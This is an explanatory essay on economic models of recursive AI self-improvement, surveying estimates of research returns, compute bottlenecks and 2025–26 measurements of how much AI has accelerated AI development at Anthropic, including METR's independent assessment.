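If people still did a quarter of all tasks, a 16-fold rise would mean growth of 32% a year over ten years, or 7% a year over 40 years. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the United States, and they think values as low as one-third are unlikely. But they think an elasticity of one-third could well block explosive growth if people still did a quarter of tasks. Unreliable AI might lead to this combination, for example if companies or governments insisted that people make all the important decisions.

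Those estimates come from an economy in which machines replace a few workers at a time. Nobody has observed an economy in which one input becomes a thousand times more plentiful while another stays fixed, and the elasticity could be much lower there. Jones and Christopher Tonetti later fitted a weak-links model to American data, but any estimate based on the past has the same problem.

The table also assumes unlimited machine labour. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most about 100 million AI workers, fewer than the American workforce. If AI adds only nine times as much labour as people already supply, output rises at most tenfold, even with full automation.

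### Experiments, energy and regulation

Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" and didn't claim that any one of them would be enough. Crops take time to grow and diseases take time to progress. Drug companies need approval from regulators, builders need planning permission, and lawyers and plumbers need licences. An AI learning a trade from scratch might have to learn at the speed of an apprentice, because it would gain experience no faster. Meanwhile, whatever AI does well would get cheap and make up only a small share of GDP.

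Besiroglu replied that companies could run more experiments at once. Instead of launching one rocket, watching it explode and trying again a year later, a company could launch dozens of designs together. This would be wasteful, but a much richer economy could afford it. Better design and simulation could also make some experiments unnecessary. Clancy found these replies speculative.

Waiting is a worse bottleneck than a shortage of workers, because extra people can't shorten it. It corresponds to the column of the laboratory example in which only one person runs experiments. If waiting made up the last quarter of tasks and the elasticity were 0.5, output could rise 4-fold instead of 16-fold. Running experiments in parallel helps only when researchers don't need the result of one test to design the next.

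Energy and land look less restrictive, at least at first. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar power as people use, and that buildings and cities cover about 1.5% of habitable land. Even if resource use grew in step with output, it could rise more than 60-fold, which would take about 16 years at 30% a year. It is less clear that construction could keep up. China grew about 10% a year for decades by copying technology that existed elsewhere. Explosive growth would require the whole world to build three times as fast, and Erdil and Besiroglu think this is possible mainly because AI would help with the building. Davidson was "deeply uncertain" about the same obstacles but thought it less than 50% likely that a bottleneck would prevent 30% growth.

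Erdil and Besiroglu judged it unlikely that regulation would block explosive growth, because the rewards for allowing AI would be so large and the cost of training a given system falls every year. They compared AI to the machines of the Industrial Revolution. England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got both out of the country, and Parliament had given up the policy by the 1840s. This example shows how hard it is to keep a technology from spreading abroad, but it is less relevant to rules on *using* a technology at home, such as drug approvals and building permits, which countries have enforced for decades despite considerable harm to themselves. Clancy also objected that expecting AI's benefits to overwhelm regulators assumes that AI is already as powerful as its proponents expect. If other bottlenecks keep the benefits modest, the pressure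 to change the rules will be modest too.

Clancy also doubted that economists can learn much from growth models about an economy so different from the one they built the models to explain. He agreed that the models point to faster growth, but thought the "world is too full of surprises" for reasoning alone to show how much faster. He suspected that the same limit would apply to AI, and that if intelligence can't predict far ahead without new data, much more intelligence may change the world less than its proponents hope.

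## The AI research loop on its own: models of 2025 and 2026

Clancy and Besiroglu's 2023 debate about explosive growth covered the whole economy, where AI would have to build houses, repair plumbing and satisfy drug regulators. Automating AI research is a much narrower task. The leading AI companies employ only thousands of researchers, who do nearly all their work on computers and can often tell from a test score whether an idea worked. By 2026 AI systems were writing most of these companies' code, and economists increasingly asked what would happen if AI took over AI research first.

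Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, focus on software because it can improve quickly. A company can use a better model for research almost at once, while factories usually need years to start producing a better chip. They estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

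The AI research loop may start sooner than the loop through the whole economy, but it is harder to sustain because r must exceed 1 when the stock of chips is fixed.

### Software, chip design and chip production

AI could speed up its own development through three loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training methods and data, so the same chips can do more research. In the chip design loop, AI designs more powerful chips, which run more AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, which requires no new ideas.

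Ord estimates that one cycle of a loop takes seconds when an AI rewrites the code around it, months when it improves the training of its successor, and decades when the cycle requires replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips.

Chip design has the better record on returns. Davidson put r at about 7 for computing hardware over the long run and about 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, though he thought both figures might be somewhat too high. If AI could do all the work of chip design, that loop would probably accelerate, but factories would still have to make each new generation of chips. Most of the models below leave chips out and cover only software. This makes them conservative in one respect, because companies would keep buying chips.

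### Estimating r for AI software

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made an influential case for the software loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine AI that can do every task in AI research while the stock of chips stays fixed. They estimate r from the record of human researchers to find out whether progress would then speed up or fade.

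Eth and Davidson used two measures of efficiency gains in language models. The computing power needed to train a model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. The amount of text a model of given quality could process per dollar doubled every 3.6 months from late 2021. The first measure leaves out improvements made after the main training run, while the second includes the effects of cheaper chips and lower profit margins. They chose a figure between the two and assumed that efficiency doubles every six months.

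Research effort is harder to measure. For image recognition, Epoch AI used the number of researchers in the field. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson compared a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, which gives an r of 4. They call this figure questionable. The table adds two later Epoch AI estimates, also included in Tadepalli's survey, that measure effort by counting published papers.

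| What improved | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Image recognition, later estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Learning to play games from less data | 1.6 | – |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | – |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – |
| Solving logic puzzles (satisfiability) | 3.5 | – |
| Algorithms in general | 4 | – |

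Forethought's best guess for AI software was 1 to 4. Eth and Davidson reached this range by raising the efficiency figures, perhaps doubling them to account for techniques such as fine-tuning, which add to the gains from better training, and perhaps doubling them again for new abilities that the figures miss. They then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2, because researchers got more chips each year during the period these data cover but would not get more in the software loop.

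The result depends on the upward adjustments, which are guesses. Without them, halving the image-recognition estimate of 1.4 to account for fixed chips gives an r of 0.7, and the loop slows down. Progress could still be fast for a while. If the first doubling of software efficiency took a month, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, a 32-fold gain in about ten months.

The counts of research effort are also incomplete. A count of papers on language leaves out some of the work behind language models, such as the computer vision research that inspired their "residual connections". A count of one company's staff leaves out the university research the company learned from. If research outside the companies grew more slowly than research inside them, as seems likely, counting both would raise the estimate of r.

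Chan and colleagues calculate from the Epoch AI estimates that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

### How many years of progress fit into one

Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated the loop in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). In their scenario, a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AIs that think 30 times as fast, so it has 900 times as much research labour and the same number of chips. The simulation then runs as follows:

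1. Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as it was in 2020–24, with a median of 8. It falls far short of 900 because the AIs share the same chips and duplicate each other's work.
2. After that, the pace depends on r, which starts somewhere between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
3. Each doubling of efficiency lowers r by a fixed amount, until r reaches zero at a ceiling between a million and ten quadrillion times the starting level.

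Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from extra computing power. If only software improves, two years of software progress at the usual rate therefore count as one year of AI progress.

| AI progress achieved | Chance within a year | Chance within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

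For comparison, three years separated GPT-2, which could barely hold a thread for a few paragraphs, from the first ChatGPT.

AI could make three years of progress in one without an intelligence explosion. In the median case, software improves eight times as fast as before, and a year at that constant pace would bring four years of AI progress. The acceleration is short-lived in the median case. If r starts at 1.2 and falls steadily to zero, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling. With a ceiling a trillion times the starting level, progress would accelerate for the first hundredfold gain and slow down over the remaining ten-billionfold gain. Ten years of progress in one is much less likely because it requires both a high r and a distant ceiling.

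The inputs are uncertain. When five AI researchers were asked directly how much such a workforce would speed up AI progress, their answers averaged a factor of 5, but when they estimated the separate sources of the speed-up, the average was 14. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the distance to the ceiling is mostly guesswork.

### Would the researchers run out of chips?

AI researchers find out what works by training models, and that takes chips. However many AIs a company has, they may end up waiting for experiments, like the designer in the two-person laboratory. Economists describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

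speed = (½ · K^ρ + ½ · L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here K is the computing power for experiments and L is research labour. Both are set to 1 today, and the speed of progress today is also 1. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ), so a negative ρ (rho) means an elasticity below 1.

Sceptics at Epoch AI pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. As L grows without limit, L^(−0.4) shrinks to zero and the speed approaches

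(½)^(1/−0.4) = 2^2.5 ≈ 5.7

An unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress less than six times as fast as today. Ideas would still be getting harder to find, so progress would slow down again from there. The ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity:

| Research labour, compared with today | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.71 | Elasticity 0.83 | Elasticity 1 |
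|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 900 times | 2.0 | 4.8 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 million times | 2.0 | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5.7 | 32 | No limit |

Davidson answers the sceptics in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He points out that economists estimate these elasticities from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, and nobody has tested the formula over a millionfold change. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, while AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to 1, probably because firms have time to reorganise to use whatever has become plentiful. Fast-thinking AIs might reorganise in days.

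His best argument is that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If training a model of a given quality takes half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of that quality. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models are informative, and that these don't need less computing power over time, because companies use each gain in efficiency to build larger models. Davidson answers that the number of experiments of that size the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero but weaker evidence against 0.7, because the number of researchers was rising at the same time.

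He concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1, so a shortage of chips would hardly matter early on but could stop the process later. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could produce a gain equal to 100,000 times more training compute in under a year.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity for AI research itself. They first worked out what an explosion requires in each case:

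- With an elasticity above 1, r has to exceed 1.
- With an elasticity of exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research has to exceed 1.
- With an elasticity below 1, ideas would have to get easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu then collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries. If companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, then researchers and computing power can easily replace each other. Measured with raw computing power, the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which implies that extra researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. But the largest models also grew, so an experiment at their scale became more expensive even as each calculation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu count experiments at that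 scale instead, the elasticity is −0.10, which is not statistically different from zero and implies that extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra chips.

Neither estimate is very reliable. Both rest on only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no data on computing power for research, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. This assumption fixes in advance the number of full-scale experiments, which the second estimate is supposed to be about. When they priced computing power differently, the first estimate of the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold.

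### Epoch AI's case for returns below 1

Suppose the elasticity is exactly 1, the middle case. Epoch AI's researchers estimated r from OpenAI's own inputs after the release of ChatGPT. Computing power grew by about 1.3 a year in logarithmic terms and staff by 0.85. About two-thirds of the research budget went on computing, so the combined input grew by

0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

Training efficiency improved by about 1.1 on the same scale, which gives an r of 1.1/1.15, or 0.96. In the software loop only labour grows, and labour accounts for a third of the input, so the effective return is about 0.3. The same correction reduces Epoch AI's higher estimates, which are based on counts of papers, to about 0.6 for language models and 0.4 for image recognition, so all three corrected estimates are below 1.

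Forethought's simulation also uses an elasticity of 1 and corrects for a fixed supply of chips, but its median r is 1.2. The difference arises largely because Davidson and Houlden then raise r to account for AI researchers becoming more intelligent as well as more numerous, though nobody knows how large that adjustment should be.

Epoch AI also questions what "software progress" consists of. If models have improved mainly because companies bought better training data, such as worked solutions written by experts, then algorithm research contributed less than the estimates of r assume. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes filtering bad text out of the training data, which is probably a one-time gain, from building practice problems for models to learn from, which could continue to yield gains. AI could do much of the work of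 building these problems.

Data is less of a constraint when a computer can check answers, because a model can generate its own attempts and learn from the successes. Some AI research can be checked this way, since an agent can change a training program and measure whether it runs faster.

Scale causes a related problem. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that algorithms for the main phase of training improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Many good ideas evidently pay off only with a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with

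C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A and T are both 100, C is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing until T rises too. In such a world, past progress in algorithms says little about a future with fixed chips. But researchers may have looked for ideas that suit large models precisely because they expected to build larger models. If chips stopped growing, they would look for other ideas, and there is little evidence on how many they would find.

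### Retraining takes months

New algorithms help only after someone has trained a model with them, and the largest training runs can take three months or more. Forethought suggests using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If efficiency improves 30-fold, a company could make the next model ten times larger and still cut a two-month run to about three weeks. If every generation repeated this, infinitely many training runs would fit into three months, so the speedup has to stop at some point. Developers can also improve a finished model with fine-tuning or better tools, which takes much less time. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their simulation in which models need retraining from scratch, and their broad conclusions stayed the same.

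Ord shows how much the time per generation matters. Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A². If improvement is continuous, A becomes infinite after one unit of time. If each generation instead takes six months and adds A² to A only when it is complete, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then, after two and a half years, about 3.3 million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is finite at every date.

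Generation times can shrink towards zero without producing a singularity if they don't shrink fast enough. If successive generations take 6 months, 3 months, 2 months, 1.5 months and so on (6/n months for the nth), the total time grows without limit. If the first takes 6 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into a year, and there is a singularity. Steadily accelerating growth therefore doesn't mean that a singularity is approaching. Monthly growth could rise from 10% to 20% to 30% and keep rising at that pace indefinitely without reaching one.

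Ord thinks it is plausible that AI will first improve at the exponential rate that human researchers can manage, then accelerate as automation shortens each generation. Once the generations can't get any shorter, growth would settle at a much faster exponential rate, and finally level off near some limit. On this view, the importance of the acceleration depends on how fast the second exponential rate is. He suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times.

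### Feedback between fields of research

Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, in their NBER working paper of April 2026, treat software research as part of a network that links fields of research to each other and to output. The strength of each link is the percentage by which a 1% rise in one stock, such as software quality or the number of chips, speeds up additions to another. These strengths form a grid of numbers, or matrix, and growth accelerates if its dominant eigenvalue is above 1. Roughly, this means that a small rise in all the stocks, in the right proportions, causes a proportionally larger rise in what researchers and factories add to them each year.

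Two research fields that speed each other up can sustain an explosion together even if neither could alone. Suppose that AI does all the research on both software and chips, that r is 0.6 in each field, and that new chips replace old ones immediately. Each doubling of research then yields 0.6 doublings of software efficiency and 0.6 doublings of chip performance, so the AI workforce doubles 1.2 times and progress accelerates. The two values of r add up, and only their sum has to exceed 1. The real delay in making chips would slow this loop, but progress would still accelerate.

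The network also partly addresses the problem of tasks that AI can't yet do. According to Chan and colleagues, the working paper finds that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even while some tasks still need people. Nobody has data on which tasks those will be or how much they will delay the rest.

Money is another link, since better AI earns revenue that pays for chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this already happens inside AI companies, whether or not AI visibly affects GDP.

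### Is the loop already sustaining itself?

Cunningham and colleagues try to answer this with current data. Their condition for the software loop is that three numbers multiply to more than 1: the return to research, the extra research that a more capable model provides, and the extra capability that more efficient algorithms provide.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. Algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year, and research inputs were also growing about threefold, so they set the return to research at 1, meaning that doubling research effort doubles efficiency. Judging by the past relationship between scores and computing power, each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain has to double research effort, or increase it by roughly 15% per point.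 Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The actual gain was probably smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

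The 9% average over 16 points may not reflect a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would be 19% a point, above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, counting every stage of development. With that figure and the same growth in research inputs, the threshold drops to about 7%, below the 9% average. However, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for AI coding rose 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing that much faster, the return to research is lower than these figures suggest.

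A self-sustaining loop might also be short-lived, because the parts of model training that AI can't improve would eventually limit the total gain. AI will probably help most where tests take little time and computing power, such as in making existing programs run faster, and some of those programs may already be within a factor of two of their maximum speed.

### Cleverer AI or cheaper AI

Most of these models treat a better AI as a larger number of the same AI. Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it gets out of each chip on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, AI produces unlimited amounts of work on the tasks it can already do, while people remain the bottleneck on the rest. If only capability improves, the same limited amount of AI labor is spread over more and more tasks. For an explosion,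 both have to improve fast enough, and each has its own version of r that must exceed 1.

Tadepalli estimates the return on capability from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR's "time horizon" is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Using the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. After removing the part of the trend that came from extra computing power, he gets a return of 3.45.

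To estimate the return for efficiency, he divides its logarithmic growth of 0.92 a year by the growth in research staff, 0.86. The result is 1.07, just above the threshold of 1. When he varies all the inputs within plausible ranges, the returns for capability and efficiency both exceed 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations. In another 37%, only the return for capability does.

Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion. His model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, and including it could only make an explosion harder. The high return on capability also assumes that longer research projects differ from METR's test tasks only in length. A year-long project may require judgement that no eight-hour task tests.

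His most useful result is that knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. Depending on its value, the rate could also reverse Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion. The companies training the largest models have the data to calculate it.

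### The models compared

| Model | Main assumption | Key parameter | Estimate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, March 2025 | AI does all AI research on fixed chips | r | 0.5–2 | Explosion plausible |
| Forethought, April 2025 | Labour and chips are hard to substitute | Elasticity of substitution | 0.83–1 | 10%–40% chance of a 100,000-fold gain within a year |
| Forethought, August 2025 | Large initial speed-up, then r falls towards a ceiling | r at the start | 0.4–3.6, median 1.2 | About 60% chance of three years' progress in one |
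| Whitfill and Wu, 2025 | Companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and chips | Elasticity of substitution | 2.58 or about 0 | Possible on the first estimate, implausible on the second |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Elasticity of 1, with labour a third of the input | r × labour's share | About 0.3–0.6 | Loop slows down |
| Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026 | Fields of research help and fund each other | Dominant eigenvalue | Must exceed 1 | Possible even if no single loop is strong enough |
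| Ord, 2026 | Each generation of AI takes time | Shortest generation time | Above zero | Very fast growth possible, singularity unlikely |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2026 | Return to research of 1 | Extra research per index point | 9%, with 15% needed | Not yet self-sustaining, but strengthening |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Capability and efficiency must both improve | Return on each | 3.45 and 1.07 | Explosion in 49% of simulations |

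## 2025 to 2026: measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

The models of the AI research loop all depend on how much faster AI makes the people who develop it. An early attempt to measure a similar effect found that AI slowed people down. In METR's trial of July 2025, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. The tools were mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, according to METR's description, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The programmers thought AI had sped them up by about 20%, but according to Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, it had slowed them down by about 20%.

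That result describes the tools of early 2025. METR later found that it couldn't run such a trial again because too many developers preferred to work with AI. The engineers and researchers it surveyed estimated their own speed-up at around twofold. But the trial showed that programmers can be wrong about whether a tool helps them at all, and much of the later evidence is people's estimates of their own productivity.

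### Time horizons and the capabilities index

METR's time horizons compare models with the time skilled people need for the same tasks, and don't rely on anyone's opinion. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* gives the horizons of three Claude models: about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. Anthropic also says the doubling time has fallen from seven months to about four. Its three examples don't show this fall, since the horizon grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second.

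By spring 2026 METR was running out of tasks long enough to test the most capable models. It estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, near the top of the range it could measure.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has lasted better, because Epoch AI can add harder tests as models master the old ones. It works rather like a chess rating. A statistical model estimates each AI's ability and each test's difficulty by finding the values that best explain which AIs passed which tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, a gain of about 17 points a year.

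Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration in four measures. It fitted eight curves to the early data, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a definite date, and checked how well each predicted the next six months, then added the next result and repeated the test. A single straight line predicted poorly on the ECI, time horizons (plotted on a logarithmic scale) and an index of mathematics tests. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

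This is good evidence that progress sped up, but not that AI caused it. Reasoning models appeared in 2024, when AI was doing little AI research, and two straight lines describe a single change of pace, not a continuing acceleration. The three measures that accelerated also consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training. Researchers need data from inside the companies to find out what AI contributes to its own development.

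### What Anthropic published about its own work

Anthropic released some of that data in its June essay. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they could produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI.

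Anthropic also ran tests with fixed goals:

- Claude had to make a program that trains a small AI run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.
- Teams of Claude agents worked on getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 of computing.
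- Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude judged the suggestions. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%.

The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The researcher had gone wrong in every case behind the 64% figure, so it doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic says that people are still better at deciding which problems matter and which results to trust.

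Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates productivity, and expects the real gain in March was somewhat below fourfold. Outsiders were more doubtful. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks exactly what the poll's question was and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. *My picture of the present in AI*, written just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimated a speed-up of about 1.6 times in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic.

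### What eight times the code implies

Kwa tried to work out research speed from the code figure. His conclusions are his own, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with them. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest case,

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

so eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8 times the research.

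One objection is that other work might be a bottleneck, making more code almost useless. Kwa replies that researchers would then have little reason to write so much of it. They would produce eight times the code only if each piece took very little time to write, which would also free most of their coding time for the other work. If code could instead easily replace other work, they would spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up per hour of coding would explain the same amount of code.

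| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.8 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.1 |

The last column barely changes, partly because the eightfold rise in code output happens to be close to the roughly 7.4-fold rise at which the elasticity matters least.

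The quality of the code matters more, because AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold. Kwa combines this with a model in which AI speeds up routine code more than critical code, and gets a research speed-up of about 1.8 to 2.1. People also use AI to write things they would not have written by hand, such as a web page for browsing their experiments. On the other hand, AI probably helps with more than code. Kwa's best guess for the speed-up in mid-2026 is about 2.5.

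Progress in AI would speed up by less than that, because it also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rule from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which the speed of progress is proportional to labour raised to the power of 0.55. If researchers were 2.5 times as productive, AI development would be about 1.7 times as fast. They would need to be 3.5 times as productive to double its speed.

### METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

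The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff examined internal test scores, computing budgets, staff numbers and records of AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR did not ask for or get access to the unreleased models. METR did learn when each model became available to most employees, so it could include models in its assessment that were never released to the public.

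METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the different estimates:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
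|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes largely from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fit the data about equally well.

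METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. Anthropic also had a slow period before late 2025, which makes almost any later pace look fast by comparison.

METR was more confident that training compute did not explain the acceleration, because Anthropic's had not been growing faster than before. METR thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One told METR that researchers used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably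 the biggest factor.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence" that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which would narrow the range of outcomes in Tadepalli's model the most. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic also redacted details about bottlenecks.

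METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of Claude, and it had sole control of its conclusions. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the process. METR has some incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies because it needs their permission to do this work. But its conclusion differed from the one Anthropic had published. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and called it plausible that the true figure was higher.

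This difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

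METR's results do not show that AI can improve itself without people. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's view that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it might soon do so.

### From a doubled pace to researchers ten times as fast

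If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the speed-up in three steps. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

1. A model's capability depends on its training compute and on the efficiency of its algorithms. Since compute grew no faster than before, better algorithms must explain the whole acceleration. If they normally provide half of all progress, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If they normally provide two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast is enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because AI may have caused only part of the speed-up.
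2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labour. Improving algorithms two to three times as fast then requires four to nine times as much effective labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. The number of human researchers grows at about its old rate, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra thinks the speed-up may need to be about tenfold.

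Cotra compares this to every researcher thinking, reading and typing ten times as fast, which she stresses is very different from giving each one nine colleagues. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that their best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her figure. But METR treated those polls as very loose evidence, and self-reports have been badly wrong before.

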